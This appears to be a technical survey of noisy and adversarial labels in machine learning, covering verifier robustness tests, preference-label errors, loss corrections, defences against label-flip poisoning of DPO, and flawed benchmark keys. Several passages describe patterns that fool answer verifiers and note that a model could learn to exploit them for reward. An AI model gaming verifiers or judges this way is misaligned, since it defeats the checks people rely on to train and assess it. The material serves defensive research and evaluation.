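A deterministic program gives the same verdict each time it checks the same answer, so a better test than rerunning it is to rewrite a correct answer in equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and see whether it accepts them all. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

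### Look where an error would pay

A random sample contains the items that people or models ordinarily produce. It may include none of the items that an attacker would invent or that a model might learn to produce for a reward. Someone therefore has to create such items and test them. For the spam filter, these could be emails with an unusual phrase that makes the filter let them through. For a verifier, they could be empty answers, single symbols or confident opening phrases with no solution after them.

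*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 such patterns on about 471 mathematics problems. Verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases. Verifiers that give a verdict directly were much harder to fool.

Some flaws are so narrow that an ordinary audit would seldom find them. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. An audit in which most answers are small numbers would probably miss this, but a model could still learn to exploit it.

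A search that finds no errors is only weak evidence of safety, because a longer search may find some. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker tried to find incorrect software patches that would pass a benchmark's tests. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt per task, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. The search also needs repeating during training, since a verifier's errors may change as the model changes.

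### Human preference labels

Preference labels record which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compares the labels in Anthropic-HH with the choices of eight highly ranked reward models. Anthropic-HH is a widely used public dataset with one part about helpfulness and another about avoiding harm.

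| Reward models that agreed with the human label | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

For about 26% of the labels, fewer than half of the reward models agreed with the label. The share was 21% for helpfulness and 39% for harmlessness, so disagreement depends on the subject. How much of the disagreement is due to labelling error is less clear, because the reward models may not match people's real preferences.

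Yeh and colleagues therefore asked three people to re-check 160 pairs of replies, and let them answer that both replies were good or both were bad. They examined pairs for which all eight models and most of these people rejected the original label, and found that the original annotator had made a clear mistake in 64% of them. In the harmlessness part, however, many pairs consisted of two bad replies, and the original annotators had to choose one. Other disagreements came from differences in taste or in how strictly people applied the same criteria. The 26% therefore includes arbitrary choices and differences of opinion as well as real mistakes.

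*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a different figure. It estimates that 39% of the labels in the same dataset are noisy, as are 47.8% of those in SHP, another set of human preferences. If 47.8% of labels were wrong at random, about 500 of them would provide as much information as one clean label. Such a high estimate probably reflects the method of checking as much as the quality of the labels.

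### Automatic answer checkers

Huang and colleagues also measured the ordinary errors of three programs that compare a model's final answer with an answer key. They ran the programs on a strong open model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets, and checked the results against GPT-4o's verdicts, which agreed closely with people's. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was about 0.99 or higher in every test. Recall, the share of correct answers that the program accepts, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the program. These programs therefore err mostly by rejecting correct answers.

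High precision does not guarantee an equally low false positive rate. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and a checker has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.99. It accepts 810 correct answers and about eight of the 100 wrong ones, so its false positive rate is about 8%.

The wrongly rejected answers follow a pattern. For instance, a program may reject 45° because the answer key has π/4. Recall was lower for stronger models, whose correct answers to harder questions are more difficult to match to the key. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, which found that 38.5% were correct. The most common reasons for rejecting these were differences in language, formatting or notation.

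Errors also cluster by question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight answers, each group made up of one small model's attempts at a single mathematics question. The correlation between verifier errors within a group was 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. At that correlation, averaging over eight answers reduces error only as much as averaging over 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent answers. The correlation was 0.69 for answers containing square roots but close to zero for answers with units.

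Difficulty could explain part of this correlation. Suppose the verifier never errs on half of the questions and errs independently on 40% of answers to the rest. The errors will then have a correlation of 0.25 across all questions, although they are independent within each question. Xin compared answers of the same form, which only partly removes the effect of difficulty. Testing equivalent versions of one correct answer would isolate the effect of format, because the question stays the same.

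## Matching the training method to the kind of error

Random errors leave a usable signal in the labels, so training should aim to recover that signal efficiently. When an attacker has chosen the errors, the strongest signal in part of the data may be one the attacker put there, so training should instead limit how far any small set of examples can move the result. A method designed for one kind of error can do worse than ordinary training on the other.

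### More labels

The simplest remedy for random noise is more data. Priebe and colleagues proved that a suitable network trained on enough data needs no correction for symmetric noise. Someone with a fixed budget still has to choose between labelling new emails and relabelling the same ones.

At 20% noise, the majority of three independent labels is wrong 10.4% of the time. By the (1 − 2η)² rule, one email with such a majority label is worth 0.63 clean labels, while three different emails with one label each are worth 1.08 in total. Labelling new emails is therefore better if they cost nothing to collect. Repeated labels are better when inputs are scarce, as with scans of a rare disease, or when the learner tends to memorise single labels. Neither method removes mistakes that the annotators share.

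### Correcting the loss

More data doesn't remove the bias that class-conditional noise causes, such as the 62% threshold in the earlier example of an annotator who often misses spam. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two ways to correct this. Both use a table of the annotator's error rates, the confusion matrix T:

| True class | Probability of the label "spam" | Probability of the label "legitimate" |
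|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Legitimate | 0.01 | 0.99 |

**Forward correction** applies the annotator's error rates to the network's predictions during training. If the network gives an email a probability p of being spam, the predicted probability of a spam label is 0.01 + 0.79p, and the loss compares this with the actual label. In the earlier group of 1,000 similar emails, each has a 55% chance of being spam, and about 44.5% have a spam label. The loss is lowest when 0.01 + 0.79p equals 0.445, which gives p = 0.55. The trained filter uses p itself, so it correctly marks these emails as spam.

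**Backward correction** leaves the predictions alone and changes the loss, using the inverse of T:

- For the label "spam", the corrected loss is 1.253 × (loss if spam) − 0.253 × (loss if legitimate).
- For the label "legitimate", it is 1.013 × (loss if legitimate) − 0.013 × (loss if spam).

Suppose the filter gives a spam email a 90% chance of being spam. The usual logarithmic loss is 0.105 with the label "spam" and 2.303 with the label "legitimate". The corrected losses are −0.451 and 2.330. The annotator labels spam emails "spam" 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.451) + 0.2 × 2.330 = 0.105, the same as the usual loss with the correct label.

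Patrini and colleagues prove that backward correction gives the right average loss for every prediction. Forward correction guarantees only that the best predictor is the same as with clean labels, and it needs a suitable loss, such as log loss. Forward correction still did better in their experiments. One likely reason is that backward correction can produce negative losses. In the example, a network that memorises a spam label can lower its loss without limit by becoming ever more confident.

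The inverse can also magnify chance variation. If an annotator mislabelled 60% of spam and 30% of legitimate mail, the multipliers would be 7 and −6 in one formula and 4 and −3 in the other. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the matrix for error-free labels before inverting the result. Forward correction avoids the inversion, an advantage that *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) also points out.

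Both corrections need the error rates. These can come from a trusted check on a sample of labels or from "perfect examples", which are inputs that certainly belong to one class. If an email is certainly spam, the probability that it is labelled spam is 0.80, which is the matching entry in T. To estimate this probability, one trains an ordinary network on the noisy labels, finds the emails it rates as most clearly spam, and reads off the label probabilities it predicts for them. This works only if every class has perfect examples and the network's probabilities are accurate. Patrini and colleagues found that estimating the rates was the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness.

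A wrong estimate of T brings the bias back. If the annotator misses 40% of spam, 33% of the 1,000 emails are labelled spam. If the miss rate in T is 20%, forward correction then gives p = 0.41, and the filter again marks all the emails as legitimate.

### Losses that need no noise rate

Symmetric losses can be used without estimating the noise. The two-class definition given earlier extends to K classes if the loss values for the K possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the prediction. One example is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. The probabilities add up to 1, so these losses add up to K − 1.

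*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the same rule minimises such a loss with clean and with noisy labels. Let L be a prediction's loss on the correct label. The losses on the other labels add up to C − L, and under symmetric noise each of those labels appears with probability η/(K − 1). The expected loss on the noisy label is therefore

(1 − η)L + η(C − L)/(K − 1) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))L + ηC/(K − 1).

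The last term is the same for every prediction, and the factor in front of L is positive when η is below (K − 1)/K, so noise keeps rules in the same order of loss, though it shrinks the gaps between them. With ten classes and 60% noise, for example, clean losses of 0.1 and 0.2 become noisy losses of 0.633 and 0.667.

*Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness* (2023) criticises the conventional theory for assuming that noise is independent of the input. The 2017 paper has a theorem for noise rates that vary between inputs, but it is weaker. If some rule has zero loss on clean labels, it remains the best rule under noise as long as every input's noise rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. If the lowest clean loss is ρ, the rule that minimises the noisy loss can have a clean loss of up to ρ/(1 − Kη/(K − 1)), where η is the highest noise rate of any input.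 With two classes, ρ = 0.05 and η = 40%, the limit is 0.25. Neither result applies when 60% of the labels on the hospital's mail are wrong.

Symmetric losses can also make a network harder to train. In a two-class network, a small change in the score changes the logarithmic loss in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the recorded label. It changes the symmetric loss above in proportion to p(1 − p). If p is 1%, these figures are 0.99 and 0.0099. With the symmetric loss, labels that the network gives a very low probability therefore have almost no effect on training. This helps when those labels are wrong, but it also stops the network from learning from the ones that are correct.

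Researchers are still working on this trade-off. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) replaces the symmetry condition with a requirement that the best prediction under the loss puts all its weight on the most probable label. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) offers a general method for making ordinary losses symmetric, with promising results on both artificial and natural noise.

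### Filtering by the model's own confidence

Another approach is to use a model to find the wrong labels. CleanLab, a widely used tool, trains a model on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest and removes examples whose labels contradict a confident prediction. Co-teaching trains two networks, each on the examples that have low loss for the other. It relies on networks learning common patterns before they memorise exceptions. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes milder versions that give suspect examples less weight or blend their labels with the model's predictions.

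Such filters don't need error rates, but the model must already be right more often than the labels it overrules. Oyen and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, each mislabelled image got one of two wrong labels set by its true class. At 20% noise, CleanLab reached about 89% accuracy whether the errors depended only on the class or also on the image. At 60% noise, it reached 73% when they depended only on the class and 57% when they also depended on the image. Co-teaching reached 43% and 35% in the same two cases.

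On artificial data with ten classes, CleanLab and Co-teaching both helped at 10% noise. At higher rates, CleanLab made little difference and Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training. CleanLab also did poorly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Oyen and colleagues suggest that the network was too inaccurate there to tell wrong labels from right ones.

### Limiting the influence of a few examples

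When an adversary chooses the errors, a defender wants a guarantee that changing any 50 examples, say, can't alter the result by more than a stated amount. The defender doesn't have to find the wrong labels for the guarantee to hold.

#### Trimming

Trimming removes the examples that could do the most harm. One version drops those that lie far from the rest or have a high loss, but the attacker's own examples may affect which ones seem unusual. Weerasinghe and colleagues describe earlier work in which a filter for unusual examples performed well when built from clean data, but an attacker could evade it and mount a stronger attack when it was built from the poisoned data.

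#### Separate partitions and a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into k separate parts, train one classifier on each part and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote. An attacker who flips one label changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

Suppose 18 of 25 classifiers call a hospital reminder legitimate and seven call it spam. In the worst case, each flipped label moves one vote from legitimate to spam, so five flips leave a majority of 13 to 12 and a sixth could reverse it. In general, the number of flips the answer is certain to survive is half the lead over the runner-up, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead is first reduced by one vote. This number is the certificate for that input, and it can never exceed k/2, where k is the number of classifiers.

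The partitions must not depend on anything the attacker can change. If the attacker can only flip labels, it is enough to sort the inputs without using their labels and deal them out to the partitions in order. If the attacker can insert or remove whole examples, a fixed formula called a hash function assigns each example to a partition using only that example. Altering an example then counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another.

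More parts allow larger certificates but leave less data for each classifier. These are the results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images:

| Parts | Accuracy if only labels are at risk | Flips that at least half of test images withstand | Accuracy if whole examples are at risk | Insertions or removals that at least half withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.9% | 25 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 90.3% | 124 | 55.7% | 5 |
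| 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 44.5% | None, as accuracy is below 50% |

The label-only version does much better because the images can be trusted. It first learns visual features from all 50,000 images without their labels, so each classifier needs few labelled images.

The same vote protects against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee holds if the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. But certifying a language model against 250 inserted documents would take at least 500 models, each trained on 1/500 of the text.

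The certificate is also pessimistic, since it assumes that a single flip can change any classifier's vote. In the email example, each of the 25 parts contains about 20 hospital reminders, and a learner that takes a majority within the group changes its answer only when 11 labels are wrong. If all 25 classifiers vote "legitimate", the certificate guarantees the result against up to 12 flips, but the attacker needs 13 × 11 = 143. Without partitions, the attacker would need 251. Splitting the data makes this learner easier to attack because the attacker needs a majority of wrong labels in only 13 of the 25 parts.

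*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improves the certificate by calculating how many label flips each classifier can withstand. With ten parts, this method certified the median CIFAR-10 test image against up to 26.5% more flips than the standard certificate did with 1,000 parts. The exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, a mathematical idealisation, and the paper uses looser bounds for ordinary networks.

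#### Limits on each source

If one person can supply many labels, a defender can limit how many each person supplies. With a cap of five spam reports per account, an attacker needs 51 accounts to supply 251 wrong labels. The cap helps only if accounts are hard to create.

In distributed training, the server can combine corrections with a more robust rule than plain averaging, such as the median, but deliberately chosen label flips still did harm in tests by El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that plain averaging can be the better choice.

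The result from Peng and colleagues depends on how much honest contributors differ. A robust rule limits the influence of unusual corrections, but honest corrections can be unusual too, for example if one hospital's computer holds only appointment reminders and another's only invoices. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned contributor's correction and the honest average, and ξ the largest for an honest contributor. With a share δ of poisoned contributors, they prove that the lasting error is of order δ²A² for plain averaging and ρ²ξ² for robust rules, where ρ is a constant that depends on the rule and on δ. A is limited because the attacker can only attach wrong labels to real inputs.

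When ξ is as large as A, plain averaging has the best order of error that any rule can achieve without knowing who is honest. The corresponding error bound for the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values, is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², where δ is the fraction of contributors who are poisoned. That factor is 1.6 when δ is 10% and 25 when it is 40%.

The experiments used ten contributors, one of them poisoned. When all ten had similar data, a simple linear classifier for handwritten digits was clearly less accurate with plain averaging than with the robust rules. When each class of images belonged to a single contributor, plain averaging was the most accurate rule, although every rule was well below the accuracy reached without an attack. None of this protects against a contributor who can send arbitrary corrections, because A then has no limit.

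#### A small trusted set

A few labels that the attacker cannot change can expose a cluster of wrong labels that cannot be detected from the rest of the data. In the earlier example with 300 wrong labels on the hospital's 500 reminders, a trusted check of 300 random emails includes about 15 reminders, all legitimate. If the learner just adds these to the other labels, about 291 wrong labels remain against 209 correct ones, and it still marks every reminder as spam. Each checked label would have to count as at least seven ordinary ones to change the outcome. It works better to use the trusted set as a test. A filter that marks all 15 trusted reminders as spam should not be used, and its errors show the defender which labels to re-check.

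The trusted set has to include the affected group. A random sample of this size would miss the mislabelled pharmacy from the previous section 22% of the time.

### A worked case: preference data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of replies by making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) designed a form of trimming for DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They studied a simplified model that scores each reply by a weighted sum of fixed features.

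Each pair contributes a gradient, which determines how training on that pair adjusts the model. Let v be the difference between the two replies' features, σ the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, and β a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The gradient is −β(1 − σ)v with the recorded preference and βσv with the preference reversed. These differ by βv, whatever the model has learned so far, so the defender can use the size of βv to measure before training how much harm a reversal could do. Reversing a preference changes only the sign of v, so an attacker cannot change a pair's rank on this measure by flipping it.

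The defence drops the K pairs with the largest impact, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. If two of ten pairs have an impact of 1.5 and the other eight have 0.2, two flips can shift the average gradient by up to 3/10 = 0.3 without the defence. With K = 2, the defence drops the two high-impact pairs, and two flips among the remaining eight can shift the average by at most 2 × 0.2/8 = 0.05.

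But dropping the two pairs also changes the average gradient when nobody has attacked. Yang and colleagues bound this bias by (K × the next-largest impact + the sum of the K largest)/N, which here is (0.4 + 3)/10 = 0.34. Together the two bounds come to 0.39, more than the 0.3 for no defence. For any set of impacts, the combined bound is never lower than the worst case without trimming. Trimming helps only if the real bias is well below its bound, which happens when the dropped pairs change the model in much the same direction as the rest. Yang and colleagues state that their theorem does not rank the methods.

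They compared the methods on 160,000 pairs from the SHP dataset and reversed 48,000 (30%) of them in each attack, which they describe as a severe stress test. The "largest-impact" attack reversed exactly the pairs that trimming removes. The "targeted" attack reversed pairs that together pushed the model towards a policy the attacker had chosen. The table shows the distance (KL divergence) between each trained model and the one trained with plain DPO on clean data, so lower is better.

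| Method | No attack | Random flips | Largest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Plain DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

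The penalty makes the model less likely to move far from its starting point. The zeros for trimming in the first column apply when the defender knows there is no attack and sets K to zero.

Trimming almost eliminated the damage from the attack it was built for. It did worse than plain DPO against the targeted attack, because it caught only 42% of the reversed pairs and discarded many correct ones. Trimming with a penalty did much better, but the penalty alone accounts for most of the gain. WDPO did best against the targeted attack, but its distance was large even on clean data.

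These are small models that learn weights for 384 fixed features, not complete language models. The distance measures how close a model is to what plain DPO would have learned, rather than the quality of the replies.

### What a mismatch costs

The noise-corrected version of DPO shows the danger of treating errors chosen by an attacker as random. It applies backward correction with a 30% error rate, so it multiplies the loss for the recorded preference by 1.75 and subtracts 0.75 times the loss for the reverse. This subtracts 0.75βv from the gradient for every pair, while each flip adds 2.5βv instead of the βv it adds in plain DPO. If 30% of pairs are flipped at random, the two changes cancel on average, since 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. They do not cancel if the attacker picks pairs that pull in the same direction. Under the targeted attack, the corrected model ended up almost four times as far from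 the clean model as plain DPO did.

In milder cases, noise correction leaves the cluster of wrong labels in place. Suppose half of the 10,000 emails are legitimate and the only errors are the 300 spam labels on hospital reminders. A correction based on class averages assumes that 6% of legitimate mail gets a spam label. Since 60% of the reminders have that label, forward correction lowers their estimated chance of being spam only from 60% to 57%. Confidence filtering makes matters worse, because the model has learned that reminders are spam and the filter therefore removes the 200 correct labels.

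Using a method designed for adversarial errors also has drawbacks when the errors are random. Under random flips, only about 30% of the pairs that trimming discarded were wrong, the same share as in the whole dataset, so it discarded about 33,600 correct preferences. It still did slightly better than plain DPO, but noise correction came about four times as close to the clean model. On clean data, trimming with K set to 48,000 gave a distance of 0.018, compared with 0.007 for a version that reduces the weight of high-impact pairs instead of dropping them.

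When trimming removes correct examples, they are often hard to replace. Suppose a small clinic sends 50 legitimate emails in an unusual format, all correctly labelled. A filter trained mostly on other mail classifies them as spam, which gives them a high loss, so a rule that drops the 300 examples with the highest loss may remove all of them. The filter then has no examples showing that the clinic's emails are legitimate.

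K is also hard to set. The guarantee fails if K is too low, and a high K removes more good data. In a smaller experiment on the Anthropic-HH preferences, where a targeted attack reversed 20% of pairs, the model's distance from the clean one was 0.082 without trimming and 0.110 when the defender dropped 32% of the pairs. When the attacker reversed only 5% of pairs, adding the penalty, with or without trimming, left the model about twice as far or further from the clean one than plain DPO did on all three datasets tested.

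The choice of method therefore depends on what the defender can find out about the errors:

| Kind of error | Method | Information needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | More labels | That the noise rate is below the threshold | The best rule, given enough data and a learner that can find it |
| Random | Symmetric loss | That the noise rate is below the threshold | The same best rule with noisy labels as with clean ones |
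| Class-conditional | Forward or backward correction | The error rates of each class | The same best rule with noisy labels as with clean ones, if the rates are right |
| Scattered errors that a model can recognise | Confidence filtering | That the model is right more often than the labels it overrules | None without further assumptions about the errors |
| Up to K chosen flips | Trimming by impact | An upper limit on K, and features that stay fixed | A limit on the shift in the average gradient, including the bias on clean data |
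| Chosen flips, insertions or removals | Partitions and a vote | Which parts of the data the attacker can change | For each input, a number of changes that cannot alter the answer |
| Chosen errors from a few contributors | Caps or robust averaging | Who supplied each example, and how much honest contributors differ | For robust averaging, an error limit that grows with the differences between honest contributors |
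| Errors concentrated in one group | A small trusted set | Correct labels that include the group | None for groups that the set misses |

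## Scoring models with flawed answer keys, judges and votes

Test scores also depend on labels. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, has an answer key. When an answer key won't work, as with essays or chat replies, a judge or a crowd of voters evaluates the answers. Errors in the key, the judgements or the votes can shrink the differences between models' scores or put the models in the wrong order.

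### A key with random errors

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions and a fraction η = 10% of the key's answers are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy θ then has an expected score of η + (1 − 2η)θ, which follows from the equation for disagreement with noisy labels.

A model that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 82%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 78%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from five points to four. Telling the two models apart with the same confidence takes about 1.6 times as many questions.

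Anyone who knows η can recover the true accuracy with θ = (score − η)/(1 − 2η), which turns 82% back into 90%. The division also magnifies the sampling error. For the better model, the 95% margin of error on 1,000 questions is 1.9 points with a perfect key and 3.0 points after the correction.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 5% of the answers in a yes-or-no key are wrong, those errors account for 23% of the mistakes recorded against a model that is right 85% of the time, and 72% of those recorded against a model that is right 98% of the time.

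Judges usually err more in one direction than the other. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for this case, which dates from 1978:

true accuracy = (score − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The denominator is Youden's J, and the judge shrinks every gap between models by this factor. Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its J was 0.50. Under such a judge, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 40% of the time scores 54%. (If the same judge supplies a training reward, the model can also learn to provoke its errors.)

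Correcting for a judge this weak leaves a lot of uncertainty. On 1,000 answers from the stronger model, a perfect judge would give a 95% margin of error of 2.5 points. With this judge, the margin is 5.4 points if its error rates are known exactly, and about 12 points if they are estimated from 200 answers that a trusted check has also marked. Unlimited test questions would only reduce the 12 points to 11, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 checked answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes an adaptive way of choosing which answers to check, which reduces the margin.

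The correction also assumes the judge has the same error rates for every model. In Fiedler's biology test, the rates differed between the two models, and correcting both scores with the same rates ranked the models in the wrong order.

### Key errors that match one model's mistakes

A weaker model can outscore a stronger one if its mistakes coincide with the answer key's. Of 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 100, the stronger model on 100 and the weaker model on 150. If the stronger model's mistakes are independent of the key's, it scores 82%, as before. If the weaker model gives the same wrong answer as the key on all 100 questions the key gets wrong, it gets those 100 points plus 850 for its correct answers, and scores 95%.

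Much less overlap is enough to reverse the order. If the weaker model shares x of the key's errors, it scores 750 + 2x points. By chance x would be about 15, which gives the 780 points calculated above. The weaker model moves ahead when x reaches 36.

This can happen if a related model wrote the key, or if the model learned the benchmark's wrong answers during training. An audit of the key can help check for it. If 10% of the key is wrong, a model that scores 95% must agree with at least half of the wrong entries.

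Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, may have found a real case. They collected the answers of 114 models to nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. For each question, they tested whether the answers were better explained by assuming that an extremely able model would always agree with the key or that it never would. If "never" fits better, stronger models agree with the key less often, so the key is suspect. Of the 200 most suspect entries, 95% were wrong, leaving aside questions with no clear best answer. GPT-5.4 decided which entries were wrong by weighing the judgements of several strong models, so errors that all these models share could have gone unnoticed.

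On the benchmarks that test reward models, most models agreed with the wrong labels about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B did so 78% of the time. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of replies from public datasets that overlap with the benchmarks' sources, so it may have learned some of the wrong labels directly. They may also have tuned it towards these benchmarks in other ways, and Land and Bikel could not tell which explanation was right. If 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, agreeing with 78% of them instead of 38% adds 1.6 points to the score, which would matter only when comparing models with similar scores.

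### Wrong labels in widely used benchmarks

About 6.7% of the answers in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, are wrong, according to an estimate cited in *Lie to Me* (2026). The errors are concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. The paper, which is mainly about whether models explain their answers faithfully, argues that the errors do not affect comparisons because every model answers the same questions. As the example above shows, this holds only if the key's errors are also unrelated to the models' mistakes.

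Audits of harder benchmarks have found many more flaws. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The average accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. The reviewers also repaired formatting and worked solutions, so a revised question did not necessarily have a wrong answer.

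*The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reported errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, the group's benchmark of research-level mathematics. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

In programming benchmarks, the answer key is a set of automated tests that a model's code must pass. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. A model that solved every task but was marked wrong on these would score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement was an artefact of the tests.

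OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, while others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. The best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so the score can't be treated as a simple underestimate of what models can do.

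Audits tend to find errors that lower scores. An auditor who checks only the questions models fail will find right answers marked wrong, but not wrong answers marked right. Some of the rise in scores after corrections comes from this selection of questions. The SWE-Bench Pro audit also suggests that automated reviews underestimate how often wrong answers are accepted. Human reviewers named weak tests, which can let wrong answers pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated review.

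Land and Bikel traced wrong labels to three main sources:

- The rule used to build the benchmark may mark the worse reply as better. One benchmark pairs a very short reply with a detailed one into which its makers have inserted a flaw, and the detailed reply can still be the more useful of the two.
- Later benchmarks copy errors from earlier ones. Mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappear in this way.
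- Some questions have no single best answer. In one, both replies correctly give an angle as 37°, but the key accepts only one.

#### Effects on the order of models

Corrections have usually changed scores more than rankings. Epoch AI reports similar rankings before and after it corrected FrontierMath. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, removing 125 questions with suspect answers raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points. The removal changed the ranking only by separating two models that had been tied.

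But flawed questions sometimes change how models rank. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without badly written questions. Removing those questions moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number at random. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests that ask for database queries, in which corrections changed the ranking of methods. A single error can also favour one developer's models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a corrected problem that only five models had got right, all from OpenAI.

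These results suggest that most errors in the answer key lower strong models' scores by about the same number of points. A ranking with wide gaps can stay the same despite many such errors, but a lead of one or two points may disappear.

#### Audits by other models

Many of these audits use language models to decide whether the key is wrong. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5.5 examined each answer, and a question counted as suspect only if a second reviewer, told to defend the key, also rejected the key's answer. On 94 questions that every model got wrong according to the key, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer. The audit found the key wrong on 59 of these. The study has released the questions for doctors to check, since the auditor may make the same mistakes as the models whose answers it accepts.

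*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) shows how much the results of a label audit can depend on the model used. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 191 labels as wrong in a sample from the test set of Anthropic-HH, the preference dataset discussed earlier. At least one of two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, agreed on 118 of these, but both agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in their confidence threshold for marking a label wrong.

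### Combining several judges

A majority vote removes most random errors. If three judges each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, either because exactly two judges err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or because all three do (0.1³ = 0.1%). With five judges, this falls to 0.9%.

Now suppose that the judges share half of their errors. On 5% of items, they all give the same wrong verdict. On the rest, each errs independently 5.3% of the time. Each judge is still wrong on 10% of items overall, but the vote helps much less:

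| Number of judges | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

No number of judges brings the error below 5%.

The number of effective votes measures this loss. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

effective votes. This is the formula that turned Xin's eight correlated answers into 1.7 independent ones. In the table's last column φ is 0.47, so nine judges carry only 1.9 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of judges would carry no more than 1/φ, or 2.1.

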